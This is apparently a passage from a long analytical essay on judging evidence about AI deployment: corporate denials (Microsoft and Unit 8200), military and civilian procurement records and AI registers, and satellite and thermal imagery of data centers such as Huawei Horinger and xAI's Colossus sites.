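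The IDF would probably have published much the same text if the officers were right, so its reply is little evidence about whether checks were careful (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). Readers who rely on news summaries may not notice this. SiliconANGLE's *IDF denies it uses AI software to target individuals in Gaza* (2024) reported the April reply as a broader denial than the IDF had made, and the 37,000 people on Lavender's list as 37,000 deaths.

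### Microsoft and Unit 8200

The Microsoft case is unusual because the same organization issued a denial, searched again and published a different answer. In early 2025, +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian reported that dozens of Israeli army units had bought cloud services from Microsoft. In February, Mednick and colleagues, drawing partly on internal company data, reported that the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI AI had risen by March 2024 to nearly 200 times its level before the October 7 attack. An Israeli intelligence officer told them that the military used Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages, which it could then cross-check with its targeting systems. Microsoft declined to comment.

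On May 15, Microsoft (2025) broke its silence and confirmed that it sold cloud and AI services to Israel's defence ministry. It said it had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza, and no evidence that the ministry had broken its terms of service. The reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. Microsoft said it could not see what happened on customers' own servers or in the ministry's work in other companies' clouds.

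Biesecker, Burke and Mednick (2025) also reported in *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war* that Microsoft did not name the outside firm it had hired or release the firm's report, and would not say whether the reviewers had consulted the Israeli military.

How much a finding of "no evidence" tells outsiders depends on how thorough the search was. Suppose there was a 50 percent chance of misuse before the search. If the search had a 90 percent chance of detecting any misuse, finding nothing lowers the probability of misuse to about 9 percent. If it had a 30 percent chance, the probability falls only to about 41 percent. Microsoft gave outsiders little basis for choosing between these figures.

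On August 6, +972 Magazine published *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, part of a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian. It drew on 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence and on leaked Microsoft documents. According to the investigation, Unit 8200 was keeping recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls in a separate area of Azure. The documents suggested that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, but did not indicate how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza.

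Microsoft replied that it had at no time "been aware of the surveillance of civilians" through its services. It did not deny that the surveillance took place. An intelligence source told the reporters that managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary had been told of audio files too large for the army's own servers, and that it was "pretty clear what it is". If the source is right, whether Microsoft lied depends, on Lackey's account, on whether its operative members include those managers or only the executives in the United States.

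After publication, the Israeli military went further in a second statement to +972 Magazine, denying that Microsoft was, or ever had been, "working with the IDF" to store or process data. Microsoft had already acknowledged in May that it supplied the defence ministry with Azure, a service for storing and processing data, so the denial could be true only on a strained reading of "working with".

Nine days after the report, Microsoft opened a second review under the law firm Covington & Burling, saying that the Guardian had raised "additional and precise allegations". On September 25 its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting. The evidence included information on the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft disabled some of the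 ministry's subscriptions.

Smith did not list the elements. He did not confirm the recordings or their use in airstrikes, and the reviewers could hardly have done so, because Microsoft's privacy commitments kept them from opening the customer's files. Microsoft had not mentioned this limit in May, although it mattered more to the case than the two limits the company did mention. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources outside Microsoft had information the company could not access.

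But the new evidence came from Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and messages, many of which the company presumably already had in May. The first review therefore seems to have failed largely because of what the reviewers looked for. They were asking whether software had harmed people, so they could overlook a bill for storage in the Netherlands that became significant once someone told them what the storage was for.

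Some coverage was less careful than Smith. SecurityWeek carried a report that Microsoft's review "had determined" that its products were helping to carry out mass surveillance. Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, reported that Microsoft had told Israeli officials something closer to this: that Unit 8200 had violated the company's terms by storing the surveillance data. Cutting off services supports the stronger version, because Microsoft risked its relationship with a government customer by doing so. But the company was also under pressure from staff and investors, so doing nothing would have been risky too.

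The head of Microsoft Israel left in May 2026. The Israeli newspaper Globes, cited in The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026), reported that headquarters had investigated whether the subsidiary was open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. In *Microsoft Took a Step Toward Human Rights Accountability* (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed the departure but complained that outsiders had to infer its connection to the inquiry.

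The inquiry closed on June 4 with Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. Covington's factual findings had not changed since September. Microsoft promised five improvements, including tighter review of national security contracts and an anonymous channel for employees' concerns. It would also look at how it manages employees' security clearances outside the United States. *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) says foreign governments issue these clearances. Employees who hold them may know things about a customer that they cannot lawfully tell head office.

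Microsoft has not published Covington's full report or a list of the services it disabled, and the summary does not mention the departures in Israel. Microsoft gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had been legitimate, but has not disclosed the ministry's reply. In the summary, Microsoft neither repeats nor withdraws its May 2025 finding that it had no evidence of harm to people in Gaza. The later evidence undermined the other finding, about the terms of service. On the question of harm, outsiders still have to weigh three intelligence sources against a search that did not open the files.

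### How far one case goes

Based on this case, outsiders faced with another corporate denial should ask whether the reviewers were looking for a specific act or for harm in general, whether they could open the customer's files, and whether they talked to the local staff who dealt with the customer. If the company answers all three questions, its claim of "no evidence" deserves some weight. The case also shows that a company's list of its own blind spots may be incomplete.

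This case cannot show how often such denials are wrong. Outsiders know about this one because insiders leaked documents and intelligence officers talked, and a correct denial seldom leads to further coverage. If 20 cloud companies announced that they had found no evidence of misuse, ten of them were wrong, and insiders exposed two of the ten, the public would see two scandals and 18 denials that nobody had disproved. It would have no easy way to tell the eight false denials from the ten true ones.

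## Procurement records and public registers of AI systems

The storage bills that Microsoft's first review seems to have overlooked were ordinary business records, which people write to get things delivered and paid for, without critics in mind. Few suppliers let outsiders see their bills, but many public bodies have to publish some of what they ask for and buy. A press office risks little by issuing a false statement, whereas a false purchase notice would waste suppliers' time. These records therefore deserve some trust on the facts they cover, though they cover fewer than people tend to assume.

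### From request to use

A purchase usually starts with a request for proposals, the buyer's public notice of what it wants to buy. Suppliers bid, the buyer chooses one, and an award notice names the winner, often with the price. The supplier then delivers the system, and the buyer's staff inspect or test it before accepting it and approving payment. The intended users can start using it only after that, and they may choose not to.

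| Record | Deployment question it helps with | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Request for proposals | Did the organization seek the system, and for what task? | Whether anyone could supply it |
| Award notice or contract | Did the organization acquire it? | Whether the supplier delivered what it promised |
| Delivery and acceptance papers | Did anyone install it? | Whether staff ever log in |
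| Renewals and orders for more user accounts | Do staff use it? | What they use it for |
| Usage logs and internal audits | For what task, and with how much checking? | Little, but outsiders seldom see them |

Public procurement records usually end at the contract award. Publication rules exist largely to keep competition fair, and losing bidders need to know who won but don't need to know how the winner's software performed a year later. The accounts department keeps the acceptance papers, which come out only through an audit, a court case or a records request. If the purchase requires a new building, building permits can add a little more public information after the award.

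Suppose that 60 percent of a ministry's requests for AI lead to an award, that suppliers deliver a working system after 80 percent of awards, and that staff use 60 percent of the working systems. The chance that a system ends up in use is then 29 percent after a request, 48 percent after an award, and 60 percent after a signed acceptance certificate. A journalist who writes "the ministry uses AI" based only on a request would be wrong about seven times in ten. These percentages are invented, and real ones would vary a great deal between ministries, but some purchases fail at every stage.

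A request also describes a task, but only the one the buyer had in mind when writing it. The invented border agency asked for software to score travellers and ended up using the package to translate messages. A renewal is better evidence of use, particularly if the agency also buys more user accounts, because somebody had to decide the software was worth paying for again. An automatic renewal is weaker evidence.

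Award notices can also name a different company from the one that made the AI. The Pentagon's use of Claude in the Maduro raid was reportedly through Palantir, so someone searching award notices for "Anthropic" could have missed it. A unit that downloads a free model may leave no purchase record.

### What China's army asks for and buys

Researchers have used procurement records extensively to study China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), which reveals little else about its AI. The PLA publishes thousands of notices to attract bids from commercial companies that have not worked with it before. The main studies come from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

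CSET's *Harnessed Lightning*, published in 2021, drew on 66,207 records from the PLA and state-owned defence companies, dated between March 30 and December 1, 2020. The researchers searched the names of 18,354 public equipment contracts for 14 keywords, including "intelligent", "unmanned" and "learning". They found 523 matches and discarded 180 on closer reading, because "learning", for example, matched contracts for military education as well as machine learning. The remaining 343 made up 1.9 percent of the public contracts, and included 121 for intelligent or autonomous vehicles and 63 for intelligence and surveillance.

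Newer studies cover later years. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) found 2,857 notices of AI-related awards from 2023 and 2024, won by 1,560 organizations. They looked more closely at the 338 organizations that had won at least two. State-owned companies and research institutes with military ties took 11 of the top 15 places, but nearly three-quarters of the 338 were companies that did not describe themselves as state-owned.

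That last figure depends on what companies choose to put on their websites, and McFaul and colleagues think many of these companies almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state. The notices are good evidence that the PLA buys from far more companies than its traditional suppliers, but much weaker evidence that those companies are independent of the government.

Award notices seldom describe a product in detail, so CSET turned to requests. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 requests from the same two years. They translated the notices with a language model, read a large subset themselves, and consulted the Chinese text during analysis. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others wanted to generate deepfakes, recognize people by their gait, or find out from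 people's phones whether they gamble.

These requests, like the Pentagon's request for a tool that seldom refuses, leave little doubt about what the buyers wanted. Probasco and colleagues acknowledge that the requests do not show whether anyone built a working system or whether the PLA adopted it. Many had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months. The researchers interpret these as trials or prototypes and suggest that the PLA may not have expected much from any one of them.

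Nobody matched the 2,857 awards to the 9,000 requests notice by notice, so the share of requests that succeeded is unknown. The ratio of about a third is not a reliable estimate, because a buyer may repeat a request that drew no good bids, or may publish a request but not the award.

In April 2026 two of the same researchers, McFaul and Bresnick, used this evidence in the ongoing debate over whether the United States should let China buy advanced American chips. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a PLA laboratory that asked in May 2025 for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which American export controls cover. Another request, from July 2024, was for time on a supercomputer and required the supplier to offer Nvidia chips. Other units asked for systems built on the Chinese company DeepSeek's language models, for tasks such as translation, controlling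 groups of unmanned vehicles and "psychological attack".

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said that the Chinese military "simply can't rely" on American chips. The requests are good evidence that some units wanted them anyway, but they don't establish that the laboratory got its sixteen chips. McFaul and Bresnick state that they cannot assess how widely the PLA uses American chips. They are less careful about the language models, and write at one point that their findings show the PLA "is deploying" them, although they cite only requests to do so.

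A procurement notice for a DeepSeek model is better evidence of eventual use than one for H100 chips, because any unit can download the model, while a supplier of H100s has to get around export controls.

### How a search shapes a count

The 2020 study found about 43 PLA contracts for AI a month, and the study of 2023 and 2024 found about 119. Because the two studies counted in different ways, these figures don't establish that the PLA's purchases of AI nearly tripled, though the purchases may have.

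For the later study, McFaul and colleagues used a list of several hundred keywords to collect possible AI notices. They then sorted the notices by title using two more lists, one of words that counted towards AI, such as "data", "software" and "server", and one of words that counted against it, such as "hospital" and "canteen". Separately, they used an OpenAI model to classify each notice according to their definition, and a person decided whenever the two results differed.

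This procedure should catch many careless errors, but it can't correct for a broad definition. The researchers included anything that "may involve" developing or deploying AI, as well as data collection and hardware that could run AI, so a virtual reality platform could count as AI-related. They excluded medical systems, even software that reads X-rays in a military hospital. Both choices are reasonable for a study of the defence industry, but a reader who sees only the total will probably imagine 2,857 purchases of products like chatbots or targeting programs.

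A narrow search has the opposite problem. Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025), from a company that sells data on China, reported that two keywords, "smart" and "intelligence", flagged 1,617 tenders in more than 850,000 records since 2020. That is about 0.2 percent, against 1.9 percent in the CSET study of 2020. Some of the gap probably comes from what each study counted as a record, since CSET based its percentage on public equipment contracts alone. Both percentages reflect the search method as much as the PLA's purchasing, so neither is a reliable estimate of the proportion of Chinese military purchases that involve AI.

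Trends within one study are more reliable because the method stays the same. McFaul and colleagues counted 1,039 notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. They call this a rise of 16 percent, though their counts show a rise of 20 percent. They lacked a set of contracts from the first four months of 2023 and declined to draw firm conclusions. Even a reliable rise in notices could mean that the PLA bought more AI, that it published more of what it bought, or that officers had started to put "intelligent" in more titles.

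Estimates of spending need even more caution. CSET judged it likely that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, and described this as a floor. It calculated the figure as 1.9 percent of an equipment budget of about $86 billion, which assumes that AI's share of spending equals its share of the number of public contracts. The AI contracts with a listed price averaged only $240,000. The true figure could be below the floor if the typical AI contract is much smaller than the typical equipment contract, or far above it if the most expensive AI projects are secret, as CSET expects.

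### Missing, mislabelled and vanished notices

About a quarter of the 66,207 records from 2020 were marked confidential or secret, and CSET often had little information about their contents. The newer studies include no classified documents. McFaul and colleagues found prices for 2,090 of the awards they studied, totaling $535.5 million over two years. Estimates of China's military spending are several hundred billion dollars a year. Probasco and colleagues found no request for a major weapons system.

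The purchases missing from the public record also differ from the published ones. Public notices are a sample of what the PLA is willing to discuss with commercial companies, so their breakdown by purpose is a poor guide to its overall priorities. If no notice mentions a certain targeting system, that is very weak evidence that the PLA lacks one, because the PLA would probably keep such a purchase secret.

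Contract labels can overstate or understate the use of AI. The cheapest AI contract in the 2020 study was for an "intelligent" sound-and-light alarm that cost about $1,300. Nearly all the vehicle contracts also used the word "intelligent", but CSET could not tell what the word meant there or whether it involved machine learning. China's leaders have told the PLA to "intelligentize", which gives sellers and officers a reason to use the word freely. Requests for network maintenance, on the other hand, seldom mentioned AI, though most asked for the collection and analysis of large amounts of data. Probasco and colleagues included such cases when in doubt, but warned that the PLA may not be applying AI in all of them.

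The 2020 records included 2,845 notices that modified or annulled an earlier one, about 4 percent of the total. CSET's count doesn't separate small corrections from cancellations, so it can't be used to calculate a cancellation rate, and a buyer can abandon a project without publishing anything. Before citing an award, a researcher should at least search for a later notice with the same project number.

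Notices can also disappear. The requests behind the 2026 *Wish List* are no longer online, and the report does not cite individual documents because they are sensitive. The researchers invite readers to contact them with questions about sources, but readers still have to trust CSET's account of the documents. CSET put the award data from its 2020 study on GitHub, where anyone can recount them. Investigators who find a revealing notice should save a dated copy in a public archive the same day.

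A military could also plant a notice to make foreign analysts believe in a program that does not exist. There is no public evidence that the PLA has done this, and it would be awkward to do on a large scale because real companies would prepare bids for the fake projects. A single startling request is easier to fake than a pattern across hundreds of notices from many units. Any given notice is unlikely to be a plant, but the likelihood is higher when it stands alone and suits the PLA's interests.

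### Governments that list their own AI

Some democracies require agencies to publish lists of the AI they use. In principle, readers can learn about later stages of deployment from such a register than from a purchase record, because the agency has to state what each system is for and whether it is in operation. But the agency writes the entries itself, so a register is an official statement, and readers need to know what it covers, just as they would with an official denial.

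The United States has the largest such list. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), is based on a 2020 executive order and a later act of Congress. The list counts "use cases". *AI in Small Business Contracting*, from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, defines a use case as a specific scenario in which AI is "designed, developed, procured, or used". Under that definition, a tool that exists only on paper and one in daily use each count as one use case.

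The US federal inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 AI use cases at 56 agencies, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them, about half. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies had retired roughly 9 percent. The inventory's total is therefore much higher than the number of ways the government was using AI.

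Even the growth rate is uncertain. Global Government Forum reports a 105 percent rise from 1,757 use cases in 2024. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* gives the 2024 total as roughly 2,133, which makes the rise 69 percent, though the article calls it more than a doubling.

Some of the growth comes only from a change in reporting. NASA reported 425 use cases, up from 18, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop that its use of AI had not changed much. The agency had begun to list research projects that it previously left out. Without NASA, the increase is about 51 percent instead of 69 percent.

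The inventory leaves out the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, the parts of government that are hardest to observe in other ways. GAO reported in October 2026 that defence officials had counted 378 AI use cases as of February. That is fewer than NASA lists, although the department is many times larger and has told its staff to adopt AI as fast as they can. The two organizations are probably counting different things. Outsiders also can't tell from a total which systems help choose targets and which sort invoices.

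Public registers cover police and immigration agencies, but with gaps. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications* reports that the Justice Department called its AI inventory incomplete and withheld some information under legal restrictions. The FBI listed 50 use cases in that inventory, up from 19 the year before. Outsiders can rely on 50 as a minimum, but a tool's absence from the list doesn't show that the FBI lacks it.

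The inventory gives only indirect evidence of how closely people check an AI's output. Agencies must mark a use as "high-impact", and apply certain safeguards, if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with serious effects on people. They marked 12 percent of uses as high-impact for 2025. They presumed another 110 uses were high-impact but then decided they were not, often because the AI was not the "principal basis" for the decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, who studied the inventory, told FedScoop that this test is "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, thinks it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision at all.

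Under the test, an agency can avoid the label by maintaining that a person makes the real decision, but outsiders want to know whether that person does more than approve the software's suggestion. Some agencies removed the label from some uses in April 2026, around the deadline for applying the safeguards or stopping the use. They may have corrected honest mistakes or found the safeguards inconvenient, and outsiders cannot tell which from the inventory alone.

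The value of auditing an inventory depends on what the auditors check. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) describes a GAO review which found that the Department of Homeland Security's inventory contained the required information. The entries still gave little detail on how well immigration enforcement tools perform. Checking that the required information is present is useful, but it can't reveal a system that the department never listed. To find one, auditors have to compare the inventory with other sources, such as contracts, software licences or interviews with staff.

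Britain's register, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, has fewer entries but collects more useful information. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly, and its template has a section on how humans review the output. The government made it mandatory for central departments in 2024, with exemptions for reasons such as national security. Compliance was slow at first, with only 33 records published by January 2025, according to a House of Commons Public Accounts Committee report that March. A register this short provides good evidence about the tools it lists but almost none about other tools in use.

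### A contract that came before the announcement

Purchase records can reveal an AI project before a public register or press office does, as happened at the Small Business Administration (SBA), which backs loans to small American companies. In January 2026 the agency signed a $300,000 contract with Palantir. Federal contracting documents called it "SBA Fraud Prevention Pilot and Bootcamp", according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The contract's title doesn't mention AI, so a keyword search for AI contracts could have missed it.

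In March the SBA published its first AI inventory. It had published none for 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*, and officials told GAO that they could not determine why. The new inventory listed seven use cases, which officials described as "not close to full implementation". In April they told GAO that the agency had paused its use of AI, except for seven pilot or pre-pilot projects.

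In July, SBA (2026) announced that it was deploying Palantir software to help identify, investigate and prosecute fraud in pandemic relief programs, formalizing a pilot it had launched earlier in the year. Anyone reading the contracting documents could have learned of the pilot about six months earlier. In September, the agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog, reported that a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans was missing from the inventory.

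The SBA may have been entitled to leave the contract out of its inventory, because the inventory was for 2025 and the contract dates from 2026. The April statement to GAO is harder to assess. FedScoop quotes GAO as mentioning a pilot that tested whether AI could report fraud in SBA data, which may be the Palantir project. If so, the seven projects exempt from the pause were not the same seven as in the inventory. Otherwise, unless another exempt project was Palantir's, the officials left out a pilot that their agency had already paid for.

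The contract showed that the SBA had bought something to fight fraud, and the July announcement showed that the agency was deploying it. The inspector general's report identified the task, describing a model that could flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general considered this a high-impact use, but SBA managers said it did not qualify. A borrower whose loan the software flags cannot learn from either position how carefully an employee will read the file before passing it to investigators.

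## Satellite and other open-source imagery

Pictures can show whether something an organization contracted to buy has arrived, if it is large and stands outdoors. The most thorough public work of this kind concerns data centers, the buildings full of specialized chips where companies train and run AI models. The research organization Epoch AI keeps an open database of the largest ones, and its *Methodology* explains how staff estimate a building's computing capacity from a picture of its roof.

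### From a rooftop to a number of chips

Epoch usually learns of a site from text such as a company announcement, news report or social media post, then searches the area. After reading that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers looked for freshly cleared land and compared the buildings they found with an Amazon data center in Indiana. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, with pixels ten meters across, are sharp enough to show cleared land and new buildings, but counting fans requires commercial images with pixels of about 30 centimeters or less.

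From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse or factory. Epoch looks for a combination of three features:

- cooling units, which are rectangular boxes with fans on top, on the roof or around the building
- backup generators, which stand in rows beside it
- a substation, which in the United States is usually a grey slab with electrical equipment on it, but in China is often indoors

The cooling units matter most, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It predicts how much heat a unit can remove from the unit's type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. Two formulas convert the result into electrical power:

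IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power the computing equipment draws. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the power capacity of the whole site divided by that of its computing equipment. When it has no better evidence, Epoch assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

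An image of one building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimates their total capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW). Epoch could check this estimate against a permit, which lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By the industry's rule of thumb, three gallons per minute correspond to 4,396 watts of cooling, so the listed capacity is equivalent to 211.7 MW, less than 1 percent above the model's estimate.

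The power of the computers themselves is less certain. Cooling capacity should lie between IT power and total facility power. With a peak PUE (the ratio of total facility power to IT power) of 1.2, the Omaha building's 210.5 MW of cooling implies between 175 and 210.5 MW of IT power.

No picture shows the chips. Epoch sometimes learns their type and number from the company, but it usually infers the type from the building's owner and opening date, using estimates of which chips each company was buying a few months earlier. It then calculates:

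number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The two overheads cover the rest of each server and the other computing equipment in the building. For chips that Nvidia did not make, Epoch sets their product at 1.74. A building with 190 MW of IT power and chips that each draw 1,000 watts (a round number for illustration) would hold about 109,000 chips. To compare sites with different chips, Epoch converts the total into "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed:

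H100-equivalents = number of chips × operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch thinks that 80 percent of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. For an estimate of 100 MW, that means a range of 71 to 140 MW. When Epoch checked its cooling model against other figures, the model's estimates were 77 to 118 percent of those figures. This probably overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch had tuned it partly on the same reference data. Manufacturers' specifications would allow errors of up to a factor of two in either direction, but Epoch has not seen errors that large when it has identified the equipment correctly.

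Epoch has six estimates of total power per building at Stargate Abilene, a Texas site that OpenAI uses. They range from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. A count of fans and a developer's published figure are probably independent, but two published figures may both come from the same press release. To avoid circular reasoning in its own work, Epoch does not use its estimate of how many chips Elon Musk's xAI owns to work out what xAI's data centers contain, because that estimate came from studying those data centers.

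Its worst published error was at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, where the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and calculated a power of 1.5 gigawatts. They caught the mistake because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size, so a similar mistake that gave a believable figure might still be in the database.

Epoch AI's forecasts provide another check. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) predicted that the first phase of Fairwater would be running in March 2026, and that Colossus 2, an xAI site in Memphis, Tennessee, would pass 1 GW of total power in February. Epoch's later estimates put Fairwater at no computing capacity in late January and about 450,000 H100-equivalents by mid-April, so the first forecast was about right. They put Colossus 2 in early April at only half its current capacity, so the second was probably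 months too early. However, this check compares Epoch's forecasts with its own estimates, so it would not reveal an error common to both.

The database is also incomplete. It started in November 2025 with 13 American sites and about 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch estimated that on December 3, 2026 it covered 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The interval is wide partly because Epoch has to estimate the world total from chip sales. The missing sites tend to be smaller than 100 MW, and many are outside the United States. Amazon's standard buildings are a separate difficulty, because they can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside.

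Users of the data should also check individual rows. The table of site sizes that Epoch published with its June 2026 analysis included a row called "TEST for cooling quantities" with the same figures as Google's Omaha site, so anyone who added up the table would have counted Omaha twice.

### Huawei's site in Horinger

Imagery is most useful where companies publish little and local permits are hard to get. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, applied Epoch's method to an Inner Mongolia campus owned by Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. The northern zone has far fewer cooling towers, so they concluded that it probably holds no powerful AI chips and left it out of their capacity estimate. That estimate was 286 MW of IT power for the four finished buildings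 in the other two zones.

Cottier and Bye also looked for signs that the buildings were running. Many satellites record each color at a slightly different moment, so a spinning fan leaves colored ghost images in the picture. Three of the four buildings showed them, and one of the three also had what looked like water vapor above its towers. Cottier and Bye estimated that these three buildings held about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of its 910B chips, equal to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. They inferred the chip types from estimates of Huawei's sales.

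Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the database page for the same site, gives a current IT power of 170 MW, rising to 216 MW once the fourth building opens. Most of the gap between 216 and 286 MW arises because Epoch multiplied the capacity by about 76 percent, the reported share of server racks in use across the wider Horinger development area. That share may be the best figure available, but satellite imagery can't confirm it, and Huawei's buildings could be fuller or emptier than others in the area.

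Cottier and Bye's main conclusion holds despite these doubts. They found that Horinger has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in the world, and even the top of their interval is only about 13 percent. But one campus can't show how much capacity China has in total. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) note in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that published estimates of China's data center capacity, for AI and all other uses, differ by a factor of 15.

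### Who uses the chips

Imagery's main limit is that it seldom shows who uses the chips or what they use them for. Epoch acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a site can leave its users unknown, because AI companies rent capacity from cloud companies under agreements that are often secret.

Satellite images of the roof of Colossus 1, xAI's first site in Memphis, would not have shown that a rival company had become a customer. Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* reports that in May 2026 Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which had acquired xAI, disclosed that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. SpaceX made the disclosure in a filing for its stock market listing.

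On the six deployment questions, pictures of data centers are good evidence that a company acquired and installed a lot of computing equipment, but weaker evidence of how much it uses. Cooling fans also run at a half-idle site, and Epoch AI puts average power consumption at 60 to 80 percent of capacity. A site's capacity limits how large a model a lab can train there, but pictures of the roof don't show whether the equipment inside is training a model, answering customers' questions or sorting intercepted phone calls. They also don't show whether anyone checks the results.

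### Permits and announcements

Permits can provide information that images lack, especially about plans. In the United States, a data center normally needs an air-quality permit because its diesel backup generators pollute. The permit lists the number of generators and the power of each. Their combined power is often close to the site's peak power demand, but some of the largest AI sites have much less backup. Building permits and other applications can also include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. Local governments differ in what they publish, so for some sites outsiders can find no permits.

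Satellite images can help show whether a company has built what its permits allow. For *Bypassing the Grid*, an analysis by the energy-data firm Cleanview, Thomas studied 59 American data centers that planned to generate their own power. He used permits to identify the turbines and engines developers had chosen, often in more detail than their press releases gave, and satellite images to check progress. At one project in New Albany, Ohio, the images showed 18 of 32 planned engines in place. The 59 projects totaled roughly 90 GW. By mid-2026, 36 percent of this capacity had a permit but was not yet under construction, and only about 2 percent was operating, partly because developers had announced most of it since the start of 2025.

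Satellite images can also contradict an announcement. In April 2025 the developer Khazna stated that the steel structures of its data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares this statement with an image from 18 days earlier that shows unfinished foundations. In August, what looked like steel framing was still only nearing completion. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but its schedule also slipped, from the third quarter of 2025 for a working site to December 2026 for the first phase.

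In January 2026, Musk posted that Colossus 2 was operational as the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world", according to a legal notice from Earthjustice, an environmental law group. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that Epoch's image showed only about 350 MW of cooling. Epoch's method allows for the true cooling capacity to be up to twice that, which would still have been too little for a gigawatt site. Epoch now estimates the site's IT power at 946 MW, or more than 1 GW with cooling included. In June it expected the site to reach roughly its present computing capacity at the start of July, so Musk's claim was probably about half a year early.

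### The Memphis turbines

At Colossus 1, outsiders used pictures to test a claim about what equipment was doing. xAI powered the site partly with portable gas turbines, which it began installing in mid-2024. That August, the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), which represents local groups opposed to the turbines, asked the county health department for any permits covering them. The department had none, according to SELC's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*. xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines in January 2025.

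In April SELC released aerial photographs that showed 35 turbines. The mayor of Memphis, Paul Young, who had been in touch with xAI, replied that "there are only 15 that are on" and that the company was storing the others at the site. Ordinary photographs could not show whether he was right, because an idle turbine looks much like a running one. SELC arranged another flight with a thermal camera. Kerr (2025) reported in the Guardian's *Elon Musk’s xAI accused of pollution over Memphis supercomputer* that 33 turbines were giving off significant heat.

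If only 15 turbines had been running, the 18 stored ones would have had to be hot for some other reason, such as a test or a very recent shutdown. That is unlikely, so the images are strong evidence that more than 15 were running when the aircraft passed over. They are slightly weaker evidence that the mayor was wrong when he spoke, because xAI could have started more turbines in the days between his statement and the flight. SELC opposed the project, but others could count the hot turbines in its pictures, and the mayor was apparently relying on what the company told him.

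Later accounts often mix up the counts, which measured different things.

| Date | Count | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Early April 2025 | 35 | Turbines on the site, from aerial photographs |
| Mid-April | 15 | Turbines running, according to the mayor |
| Late April | 33 | Turbines giving off heat, from thermal images |
| July 2 | 15 | Turbines the county's new permit allowed |
| Around the same time | 24 | Turbines on the site, from further images |
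| October 19 | 12 | Turbines visible in a satellite image |

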